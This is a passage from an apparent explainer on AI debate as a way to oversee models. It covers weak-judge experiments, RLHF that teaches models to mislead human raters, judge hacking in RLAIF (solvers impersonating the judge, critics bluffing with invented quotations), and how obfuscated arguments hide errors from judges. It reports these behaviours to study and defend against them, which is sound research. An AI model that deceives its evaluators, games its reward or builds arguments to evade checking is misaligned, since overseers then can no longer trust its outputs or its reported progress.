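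The fall for gpt-oss is too large to explain easily as sampling error, since each rate for the code tasks has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 13 points. The labels behind these rates are less certain, because Claude Opus assigned all of them and no person checked them. Opus also knew the outcome, since the questionnaire it filled in depended on whether the judge's verdict was right. It labeled the Claude judge's transcripts too, so self-preference could partly explain that judge's near-perfect rates.

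Better coding also matters because the verification rates are the main evidence that the judge did not just copy the critic. In the pairs where debate helped, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's, which would also happen if the judge had copied it.

Neither unsuccessful pair met either condition, so the experiment can't show whether one condition would be enough alone. With only five pairs, there are ten ways to pick two, so a measure unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the two unsuccessful pairs last. The researchers looked at several measures, which makes a chance match more likely. The successful pairs were also the most capable, and Elasky and colleagues say they cannot cleanly separate the critic's advantage from general ability.

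### Checks that were not really checks

In some transcripts, the judge appears to check the argument but does not. In one programming task, the program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total *s*. The proposer's program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge ran through the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, none of which could have exposed the error. It then wrote a table full of tick marks and accepted the program.

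In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge recalculated it and tried a new case, with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The smallest possible total for three nodes is 5, so the program should have refused this case, but it did not. The judge rejected the program.

gpt-oss-20B had a similar opportunity and missed it. The proposer's program printed 4 when the input was 0, but the right answer was 1. The critic named this input, although it misreported what the program would print. The judge then produced a table according to which the program had a special rule for 0. No such rule existed, and the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

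A judge can also invent an error. The Qwen judge once rejected a correct program that both debaters had endorsed. It claimed that one line would corrupt a list, but the line above prevented that. Coders therefore can't label a passage "tested" just because it contains a table or a worked example. They need to repeat the work and record separately whether the judge did it correctly.

The kind of mistake varied with the task. In 89% to 100% of the cases where a judge wrongly accepted an answer to a logic puzzle, it had adopted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against that rule instead of against the puzzle. A judge in the bus-lane example would make the same mistake if it carefully confirmed that fumes trigger asthma but didn't check whether the lane had reduced them. On the programming tasks, the two judges that did not benefit from debate mostly repeated the proposer's claims and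 treated that as checking them.

### Why rebuttals added nothing measurable

The researchers also ran a shorter format in which the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict in the short and full formats 94% to 99% of the time, and macro-F1 scores did not differ significantly between the two formats.

The most likely reason is that the critic's opening already contained the key objection. The judge could see the whole problem, so once it had traced the suggested case, later speeches could add little. But in the 2023 debates, the judge could not see the story and each round could bring new quotes, which may be why stopping after one round caused errors.

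The critics also made poor use of their later turns. One claimed that a logic answer contained a 7 where it had a 6. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated its claim. Another critic left out a step when tracing a correct program. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic restated the same trace.

Rebuttals changed 104 verdicts by the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection. The judge accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones, and its error rate hardly changed.

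These results apply to judging with current models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) leaves open whether later speeches are useless or whether models have yet to learn how to use them. For now, an overseer who needs a single verdict on a task of this kind can save money by asking for one critique and no rebuttals.

### A test to run before relying on a judge

Elasky and colleagues recommend checking both conditions on a small set of labelled examples before using debate on a new kind of task. An overseer could do this in five steps:

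1. Collect answers to tasks like the ones the judge will face, including plenty of wrong answers, and record which are right.
2. Have the judge and the critic classify each answer separately, and compare their macro-F1 scores.
3. Show the judge the critic's opening, and see whether its score rises.
4. Code a sample of the transcripts, with the right answers hidden, for whether the judge tested the critic's main objection.
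5. Repeat the third step with some false objections mixed in.

The last step, which is not in their proposal, separates judges who check the argument from those who copy the critic. A judge who copies a good critic will pass the third step but will also accept the false objections. Real critics also make false objections, and on the programming tasks they rejected a correct answer in 3.0% to 10.7% of their decisions.

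If the critic is no better than the judge, the overseer needs a better critic, and extra rounds are unlikely to help. If the critic is better but the judge only summarises its argument, the judge or its instructions need to change. Elasky and colleagues suggest having the judge compare the proposer's framing of the problem with the critic's and name the check that would best decide between them, but have not tested this. Any new instructions need to be tested on the judge that will use them. The simpler instructions that helped the Qwen judge in consultancy lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format, partly because that judge produced more badly formatted verdicts.

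Arguments like the bus-lane one have no hidden tests to show which verdicts are right, so the overseer can make the labelled examples by changing the evidence while keeping the arguments the same. The earlier test did this by adding air measurements to the file.

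## Training a model against a judge without teaching it to mislead

When a judge's verdicts are used as a training reward, the judge's mistakes affect what the model learns to write. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. This process reinforces answers the judge scored highly by mistake along with those that earned high scores by being right.

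Suppose a model's answers are either right, clumsily wrong or convincingly wrong. The judge approves 90% of the right ones, 20% of the clumsy ones and 95% of the convincing ones. In a simplified round of training, each kind's share of the answers changes in proportion to its approval rate. These invented figures give:

| Stage | Right | Clumsily wrong | Convincingly wrong | Judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
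| Start | 50% | 40% | 10% | 62.5% |
| After 3 rounds | 80% | 1% | 19% | 90.5% |
| After 30 rounds | 50% | 0% | 50% | 92.5% |

Accuracy rises at first because training removes the clumsy errors. After that, almost every answer is either right or convincingly wrong, and the judge's slight preference for convincing errors gradually reverses the gain. Approval rises throughout, so a developer who watched only approval would see steady progress. Accuracy falls even though the judge is as careful as before, because the judge would still catch 80% of the clumsy errors but the model has stopped making them.

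### More approval from people, but hardly more accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect with human judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training chat models that involves three rewards. The true reward is whether the answer is right. The human reward is what a person with limited time thinks of it. Asking a person about every answer costs too much, so developers train on a third reward, an automatic imitation of human ratings, which inherits the raters' weaknesses.

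The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about QuALITY stories and articles and another to write programs. They tried two automatic rewards for the question-answering model, one based on ratings of arguments about the same kind of text and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. Then 35 readers, with three minutes per question, and ten programmers, with ten minutes per program, judged outputs from before and after training.

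| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely rose in any of the three cases. The false positive rates before and after training cover the same questions, all of which the model got wrong both times. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and ran slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

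Before training, the question-answering model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other, and readers noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. In an argument about open-access publishing, it made up economic statistics, and the reader cited them as a reason for agreeing. Training also made programs harder to read, so people tended to run tests instead of following the logic. Some wrong programs then passed every test the evaluator wrote.

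Models trained on true answers, by comparison, became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often, so the fault lay mainly in the reward. The models were small, and judges with more than a few minutes would probably have caught more errors. But a detector that read a model's internal activity did not help much. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, and was little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' programs.

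### A weaker judge that never changes

An AI model can also replace the human judge, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers to test whether a critic can stop a model from exploiting such a judge.

A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both solver and critic, and learned from both roles. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model whose weights stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

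The solver wrote a solution, the critic argued against it, and the judge gave eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer was right. If six favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In a simpler version, the judge read the solution without a critic. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded the solver directly for correct answers.

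### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Kenton and colleagues identified judge hacking by a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient. It measures how well the verdicts match the true answers, from −1 (always the opposite) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (perfect). Let *TP* be the number of right answers the judge accepts, *FN* the right answers it rejects, *FP* the wrong answers it accepts and *TN* the wrong answers it rejects. The coefficient is

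(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

Take 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and two invented judges:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 54 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 66% | 0.62 |
| Late in training | 58 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 90% | 0.27 |

The calculation is (54 × 28 − 12 × 6) / √(66 × 60 × 40 × 34), or 1,440 / 2,321, for the early judge and (58 × 8 − 32 × 2) / √(90 × 60 × 40 × 10), or 400 / 1,470, for the late one. The model's reward has risen by more than a third, although it has solved no more problems than before.

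The coefficient also depends somewhat on how many answers are right. If the early judge judged answers the same way but 90 out of 100 were right, it would score only 0.49. This dependence is a minor concern in the mathematics experiment, where accuracy stayed in a narrower range. With 75 right answers out of 100, the same judge would score 0.60.

### What the solver learned without a critic

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's coefficient declined steadily. About 90% of the solver's outputs contained text impersonating the judge or the critic when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Because the judge was frozen, this change must have come from what it was reading.

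In one problem, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile. The boss adds nine letters to the pile in order over the day, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The solver had to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. It answered 128 and wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", using the critic's name although no critic was present. It then wrote a favourable explanation on the judge's behalf and mentioned being rewarded.

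The solver assumed that letter 9 would always be the first one typed after lunch. But the secretary may already have typed it, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. Allowing for these cases gives 704. The judge repeated the solver's reasoning, including the false assumption, and approved the answer.

### What changed with a critic

With a critic, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer. The solver did not show the same hacking behaviours late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one exchange, the solver picked an unreachable minimum value. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that, at that value, an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one, and the judge rejected the answer.

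| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers, but it raised peak accuracy by only about two points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the version with a critic really had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

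They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy is highest, and so can't stop training at that point.

Slower training may explain part of this stability. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver's solutions. A model that learns more slowly may take longer to start fooling the judge. A run with the same slower training but no critic would show how much the critic contributed. Slower learning alone would not obviously explain the higher peak, though.

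Other attempts to help the judge failed. Showing it two solutions and asking which was better led to faster hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Requiring the solver to write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and did not stop accuracy from falling later.

In another test, the researchers told the solver to produce convincing wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower but rose to a similar peak during training. They suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding an error. They call this a relatively mild test because an instruction is probably easier to override than a habit learned in training.

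### What the critics learned

The critic's reward also depends on the judge, so training can teach the critic to exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs with no length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge favoured longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a post with the same title as the paper, that accuracy collapsed.

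The researchers therefore penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, but let the critic reason privately at any length. The limits kept training stable, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players.

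Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a word limit can keep a critic from explaining them fully. A critic could point out the missing fume measurements in the bus-lane argument in one sentence, but might need more space to show how several reasonable-looking choices in a long statistical analysis combined to produce the result.

The critic's instructions did not keep it honest. One version of the instructions told it to confirm right answers and raise only errors that affected the result. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic with openly adversarial instructions. Some of its objections were real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles about wording, such as whether the problem referred to real or complex numbers.

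Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts. After training, the developer discards the critic and keeps only the solver's first answer. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton say the critic's warnings in capitals about "catastrophic" flaws do not inspire confidence. A critic that wins this way has less incentive to look for the actual error.

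A weaker judge made this worse. When the researchers removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic relied mostly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Quotation-checking software, which earlier debate experiments used, would catch the invented quotations but would not show whether the solver had misread the problem.

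The weakened judge's verdicts were most reliable when it saw both a critique and the solver's rebuttal, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with neither. With a rebuttal, its accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with only a critique. The weakened judge also paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal, even though the solver's rebuttals included capital letters and accusations. Rebuttals did not clearly help the normal judge.

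The researchers also trained critics using the true answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so fairly well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn what worked, or too hard to change.

### Other experiments with mixed results

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which compared debate with three kinds of consultancy, had already found a benefit from debate training. Its debaters, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, were trained on pairs of their own speeches to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in their side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts. As the debaters improved, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training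 consultants to persuade the same judge brought no such gain.

Debate training also led models to quote 96% more words from the story, while consultancy training led them to quote 70% fewer, although the second change was barely significant. In the final consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from its first. Judges may notice missing evidence more easily when an opponent provides some. Because the researchers assigned each debater a side, the study shows that debates became more informative but doesn't show that the model's own answers became more accurate.

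In a concurrent 2026 experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the solver again became more accurate on mathematics problems, but the critic learned to make spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. In a version with more turns, the critic would first say that an answer seemed correct, then call it wrong in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

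A solver's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, because a judge whose individual verdicts are unreliable can still reward right answers more often than wrong ones. For example, a judge that accepts only 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones is three times as likely to reward a right answer as a wrong one. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) makes the same point about judges that are informative on average.

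Arcadia used a cheaper substitute for training. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each of 28 coding, logic and formal-proof questions, with 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. They then calculated what would happen if the solver always submitted the best of *n* randomly drawn solutions, as scored by the judge. If *N* solutions are in order from worst to best, the chance of submitting the one in position *r* is

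(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

The first term is the chance that none of the draws is better than this solution, and the second is the chance that all of them are worse. With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being submitted when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. The same method, applied to critiques, shows what happens when the critic also tries harder to win.

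On the coding questions, choosing solutions that the judge scored highly lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but choosing the most effective critiques added almost nothing overall. Rebuttals helped on the coding and logic questions and hurt on the formal proofs. A follow-up analysis found that most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over several of them, which makes the score more stable without requiring a more skilful critic.

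A winning critique could also be wrong. One program used a faulty formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point in a network. For a walk starting at the middle of three points in a line, the formula gives 6. The most effective critique gave the answer as 4, and the judge's estimated probability that the program was right dropped to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the walk reaches one neighbour in one step and then needs four more on average to reach the other. The judge reached the right verdict based on a false calculation, and might have been just as impressed by a false calculation against a correct program.

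### Why the results differ

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that an untrained critic provided nearly all the benefit, but Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that fixed critics did no better than no critic.

The critics' starting ability probably explains some of the difference. Arcadia used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the critic with a weaker judge, so the critic may already have had the advantage that Elasky and colleagues consider necessary. In the mathematics experiment, the model still had to learn to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

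A long training run also puts more pressure on the solver than picking the best of ten answers. Picking the best answer favours a trick only if one of the ten contains it, and the choice doesn't change how the solver answers the next question. In training, a trick that works once can spread to the solver's answers to every question. The solver could also learn which errors a fixed critic always misses, just as it learns what the judge misses, while a critic that trains alongside it has a chance to learn to spot them.

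The critic's freedom also matters. Kenton and colleagues had to limit how much their critic could write, while the critics in the concurrent experiment had the last word. Kenton and colleagues also note that the models in that experiment had nearly mastered the easier problems, and they think this is why the researchers restricted the models' reasoning. The two experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference was decisive.

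*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate (2026)* finds, in a theoretical analysis, that even a few errors in the judge's feedback can cause a disproportionate loss of accuracy when a model learns through debate. It also finds that debate can work less well when the debaters compete than when they cooperate. However, cooperation would bring back the risk that they collude against the judge.

### Signs of judge hacking during training

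A developer can look for judge hacking in several ways:

1. **Known answers.** Set aside questions with known answers, and track accuracy, false positives and the Matthews coefficient throughout training. Approval on new questions is not enough. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did, perhaps because the same weakness in a judge works on many questions.
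2. **A second judge.** Have a model that played no part in training judge the same outputs. In the 2024 debate study, the debaters' success with the training judge correlated at 0.98 with their success with an untrained GPT-4o, compared with only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants seem to have learned partly what appealed to one particular judge.
3. **Odd text.** Look for approval written in the judge's name, remarks about reward, claims that the question is flawed, and sudden use of capitals. Read a random sample as well as searching for phrases.
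4. **Length.** Watch for critiques that keep growing and judge's responses that keep shrinking. Shorter responses are a reason to read the transcripts, not proof of hacking, since the weakened judge's responses shrank with and without a critic.
5. **Wrong rejections.** Track how often the judge rejects right answers and how often the critic concedes. A developer who looks only for false positives will miss a critic that has learned to make the judge reject everything.

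### Questions without an answer key

The researchers could see all this because they used mathematics problems, each with a single correct answer that they knew. On a question about policy or the quality of an essay, the reward could rise in the same way, but no one could plot accuracy beside it. Kenton and colleagues warn that a plausible but unsound argument may also be harder for a judge to recognise in such subjects, where it has no firm calculation to rely on.

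Even in mathematics, the experiment measured only whether the final answer was right, so a solver could reach it by faulty reasoning and still earn the full reward. This also made the judge's task harder, because after finding a mistake in a solution, the judge had to work out whether the final answer was still correct.

For subjects without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth while training smaller models. That would reveal errors the stronger model can detect, but not those it shares with the judge.

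Labeling whether evidence supports an argument is sometimes easier than labeling whether its conclusion is true. A developer can therefore repeat the earlier bus-lane test throughout training, with and without air measurements in the evidence file. If the judge's approval rises equally for both versions, the model is learning to persuade the judge without evidence.

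## Arguments whose error nobody can point to

An opponent can expose the bus-lane argument by asking for the fume measurements. This approach fails against an obfuscated argument, which is long and contains an error that neither the judge nor the opponent can find with the effort available. The opponent may be certain that the conclusion is false and still lose, because they can't name a claim for the judge to check.

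### Debates about physics puzzles

The problem emerged from debates between people. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at OpenAI used human experts in 2019 as stand-ins for highly capable AI systems. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, another defended a clearly worse answer, and a judge without their expertise had to choose. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts.

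The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates were unreliable even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Whenever the researchers found a trick that helped the dishonest debater, they changed the rules and tried again. This was a quick way to find weaknesses, but it didn't measure how often each trick worked. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe the main changes:

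| The dishonest debater's advantage | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Each side lists short claims and objections. One disputed claim becomes the topic of the next round, and the last round decides the debate. |
| Making true claims that mislead when taken together | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims favour. |
| Switching between two meanings of a phrase | Cross-examination |
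| Returning to the same question again and again | A debater pays some points to choose the next topic. |
| Claiming to be 99.99% sure when 98% is right | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of for winning. |
| Making two claims when the opponent knows only that they can't both be true | The opponent judges the second claim on the assumption that the first is true. |

### Cross-examination

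In a debate about a floating iceberg with air inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "Its displacement" could mean the volume that the ice takes up below the waterline, or the volume that the ice and air take up together. The volume of the ice below the waterline does increase, but the water would spill over only if the combined volume increased, and it doesn't. The debater could defend each step by choosing the meaning that suited that step.

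Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater as it was when it made the statement, before it knew which step the opponent would attack. If the copy answers "ice only", the opponent attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "ice and air", the opponent attacks the claim that displacement increases. If several copies disagree, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. AI models are easy to copy, but human debaters can't be copied, so the team suggested questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. They had not yet tried this.

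In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. This result assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can find any error. In practice, cross-examination forces a debater to give consistent answers. It does not stop a debater from making a flawed argument if the answers are consistent and the debater doesn't know where the error is either.

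### How to hide an error from yourself

Elizabeth Barnes ran into an early case while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water squirts equally far from both, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say which step failed.

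Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both points in the same way.

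Formal logic shows why this works. Suppose *F* is false, and *A* is a claim with a 50% chance of being true. The debater asserts two things:

1. *A*
2. If *A*, then *F*

To defend a false claim *F*, a debater can pick a claim *A* that has a 50% chance of being true, then assert *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these assertions is false. If *A* is true, the second is false because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition is not met. The debater can split each assertion again using another claim with a 50% chance of being true, which gives four assertions, still with only one false. After seven rounds of splitting there are 128, and any of them is equally likely to be the false one. The debater has built the argument without knowing where its error is.

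Factoring is a more familiar example. RSA-2048 is a number hundreds of digits long that is known to have prime factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater can deny that these factors exist by claiming that there are none below some number *X* and none above *X*. The honest debater can prove with a standard test that the factors exist, so at least one claim must be false. But if they could reliably tell which one, they could factor the number.

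Barnes and Christiano believed they could build arguments of this kind for every physics question they had been studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### Why "there is an error somewhere" settles nothing

Take an argument with 100 steps, all of them necessary, and suppose each is 99% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole argument is right is

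0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The argument is probably wrong, although no single step looks suspicious. If exactly one of its 100 steps contains an error, a judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

Finding no error also tells the judge little. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that the argument is sound or that it has exactly one error. After checking *k* random steps and finding them all right, the judge should believe it is sound with probability 100/(200 − *k*):

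| Steps checked, all right | Probability that the argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 52.6% |
| 50 | 66.7% |
| 89 | 90.1% |

The judge has to check 89 of the 100 steps to be 90% sure, which leaves little for a debate to save.

A debate is supposed to reduce the judge's work by having the opponent say where to look for the error. In the prime-counting example from 2018, the opponent, Bob, could always name the half that contained the error because he could count the primes himself. If he had to guess which half of a 100-step argument contained the error, and guess again each time that half was split, he would have about a 1 in 100 chance of reaching it, the same as if he picked a step at random.

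An honest debater who cannot locate the error in a long argument can say only that there is one somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who says that errors are unlikely, and another who says that at least one is likely. Always accepting the objection would let debaters defeat any long argument, while always dismissing it would let any false conclusion win with a long enough argument.

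A judge can't identify the dishonest argument by its length alone, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of some honest arguments about physics, and each already had around 30 claims. The debaters' largest disagreement over the final claims was between about 100% and 96% confidence. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject.

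The judge could do better by knowing how easily the opponent should have found an error. For RSA-2048, the honest debater can explain that checking the proof behind the standard test is much easier than factoring the number, so an opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that the proof is correct. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat a debate. In physics, however, an expert may distrust an argument because of experience with many similar problems, and that experience is hard to convey to a layperson.

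They conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough that the debaters could find even a single flaw, or robust enough that it would be wrong only if it had many flaws. Later work has tried both approaches.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, take the approach of making every step checkable. Their protocol is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. In simplified form:

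1. Alice writes out her whole solution in steps that a person could check.
2. Bob compares each step with what he would have written and names one that is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person if it needs human judgment.

In the 100-step example, Bob checks all 100 steps and the judge checks one. If the solution takes *T* steps and *S* units of memory, the debaters' work grows roughly as *T* log *T* and the judge's as *S* log *T*, while the number of questions a person must answer stays constant. A person could therefore help train a model to draft contracts by judging a fixed number of sentences, however long the contracts were. The honest debater can win even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

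Alice can no longer just assert that RSA-2048 has no factor below *X*. She would have to write out a check of every candidate, which would take impossibly long. The same rule blocks honest arguments that are too long to write out in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that this can happen even when a version an AI could check is quite short. The protocol therefore assumes that the debaters can produce the complete reasoning in a form a person can check, and predict how a person would judge each step.

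### Putting probabilities on subclaims

A recursive debate avoids writing everything out by exploring only one branch of the argument, but then Bob has to know which branch is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, remove that requirement:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely it is to be right.
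2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process for that subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice is rewarded when Bob's opening estimate favours her answer and when she correctly says which way his probabilities are wrong. Suppose her 100-step argument has one error that neither can find. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0% and each step 99%. In a simplified one-round version, Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If a person judges the step right, she gains 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and if wrong, she loses 0.99. Her average gain is

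0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Bob wins without finding the error, because Alice can't find it either.

A dishonest Bob could give the same probabilities for a sound argument. Alice would then gain only 0.01 whichever step she chose, which is a very small reward for being right. The protocol therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that errors in the subclaims' probabilities can change the conclusion's probability by at most *ρ* times the largest error. To change a conclusion from certainly true to certainly false, Bob must then get at least one subclaim's probability wrong by at least 1/*ρ*.

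For the 100-step argument, *ρ* is 100, so an error of one percentage point per step is enough. Suppose instead that 60 of 90 studies find a drug effective, and the claim is that most studies do. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. Even if Bob spreads his doubt evenly, he has to lower the probability of each of the 60 by 15/60, or 25 percentage points. Here *ρ* is 4, so Alice has a much larger error to point out.

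The stakes also rise each round, so Alice's gains when a person finally judges a claim outweigh what Bob gained by lying earlier. The proof requires several further conditions:

- An honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim she raises.
- People must judge the final claims correctly.
- Alice has to commit to a strategy first, with Bob then finding a good response to it.
- Alice can offer only a few subclaims at a time. Bob's computing cost includes a factor of 2³*^q* for *q* subclaims, which is 512 for three and over a billion for ten.

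The protocol rejects a sound argument if no stable version of it exists. The protocol therefore needs stable arguments to accept right answers, but Bob can still defeat wrong answers without stability, at least on average over many questions.

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and are now among the paper's authors. By contrast, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had a central theorem of the 2023 work checked by computer in the proof language Lean.

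### Sampling from the argument

Li and colleagues later designed a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, meaning that *ρ* exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. They repeat this for a fixed number of levels, and a person judges the last claim.

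Suppose Alice says that 60 of the 90 studies are sound and support the drug. If fewer than a majority actually do, at least 15 of her 60 are bad, and Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a bad one at random. If she says 46 of the 90 instead, a single bad study removes her majority. Bob can then point out that *ρ* is 46, and Alice loses because the limit is 4.

With *d* levels, one run has at least a 1/*ρ^d* chance of catching a false conclusion. Suppose an argument has three levels, each claim splits into 90 subclaims at every level, and *ρ* is 4. One run then has at least a 1 in 64 chance, and 191 runs have at least a 95% chance. Checking the whole argument would mean judging 729,000 final claims.

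If people judge the final claims perfectly, an honest Alice never loses under this protocol, so a single loss proves her wrong. But if they make independent errors 1% of the time, an honest Alice has about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 runs. An overseer would need several people to judge each final claim, or another way to allow for mistakes.

The protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for each question rather than on average, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that it is instance-optimal, meaning that for any particular argument, no protocol that questions people without knowing how they arrive at their answers can use substantially fewer than about *ρ^d* questions.

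That limit means the 100-step argument remains a problem. With a *ρ* of 100, it would fail the sensitivity test even if every step were right. Alice could present it as nested pairs of claims, each with a *ρ* of 2, but that would take seven levels and leave only a 1 in 128 chance of catching an error in one run.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes an alternative to debate that uses one AI system and no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, it still needs either a computation that works even when a small share of the human answers are wrong, or a particular algebraic structure in those answers.

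### How much the judge has to read

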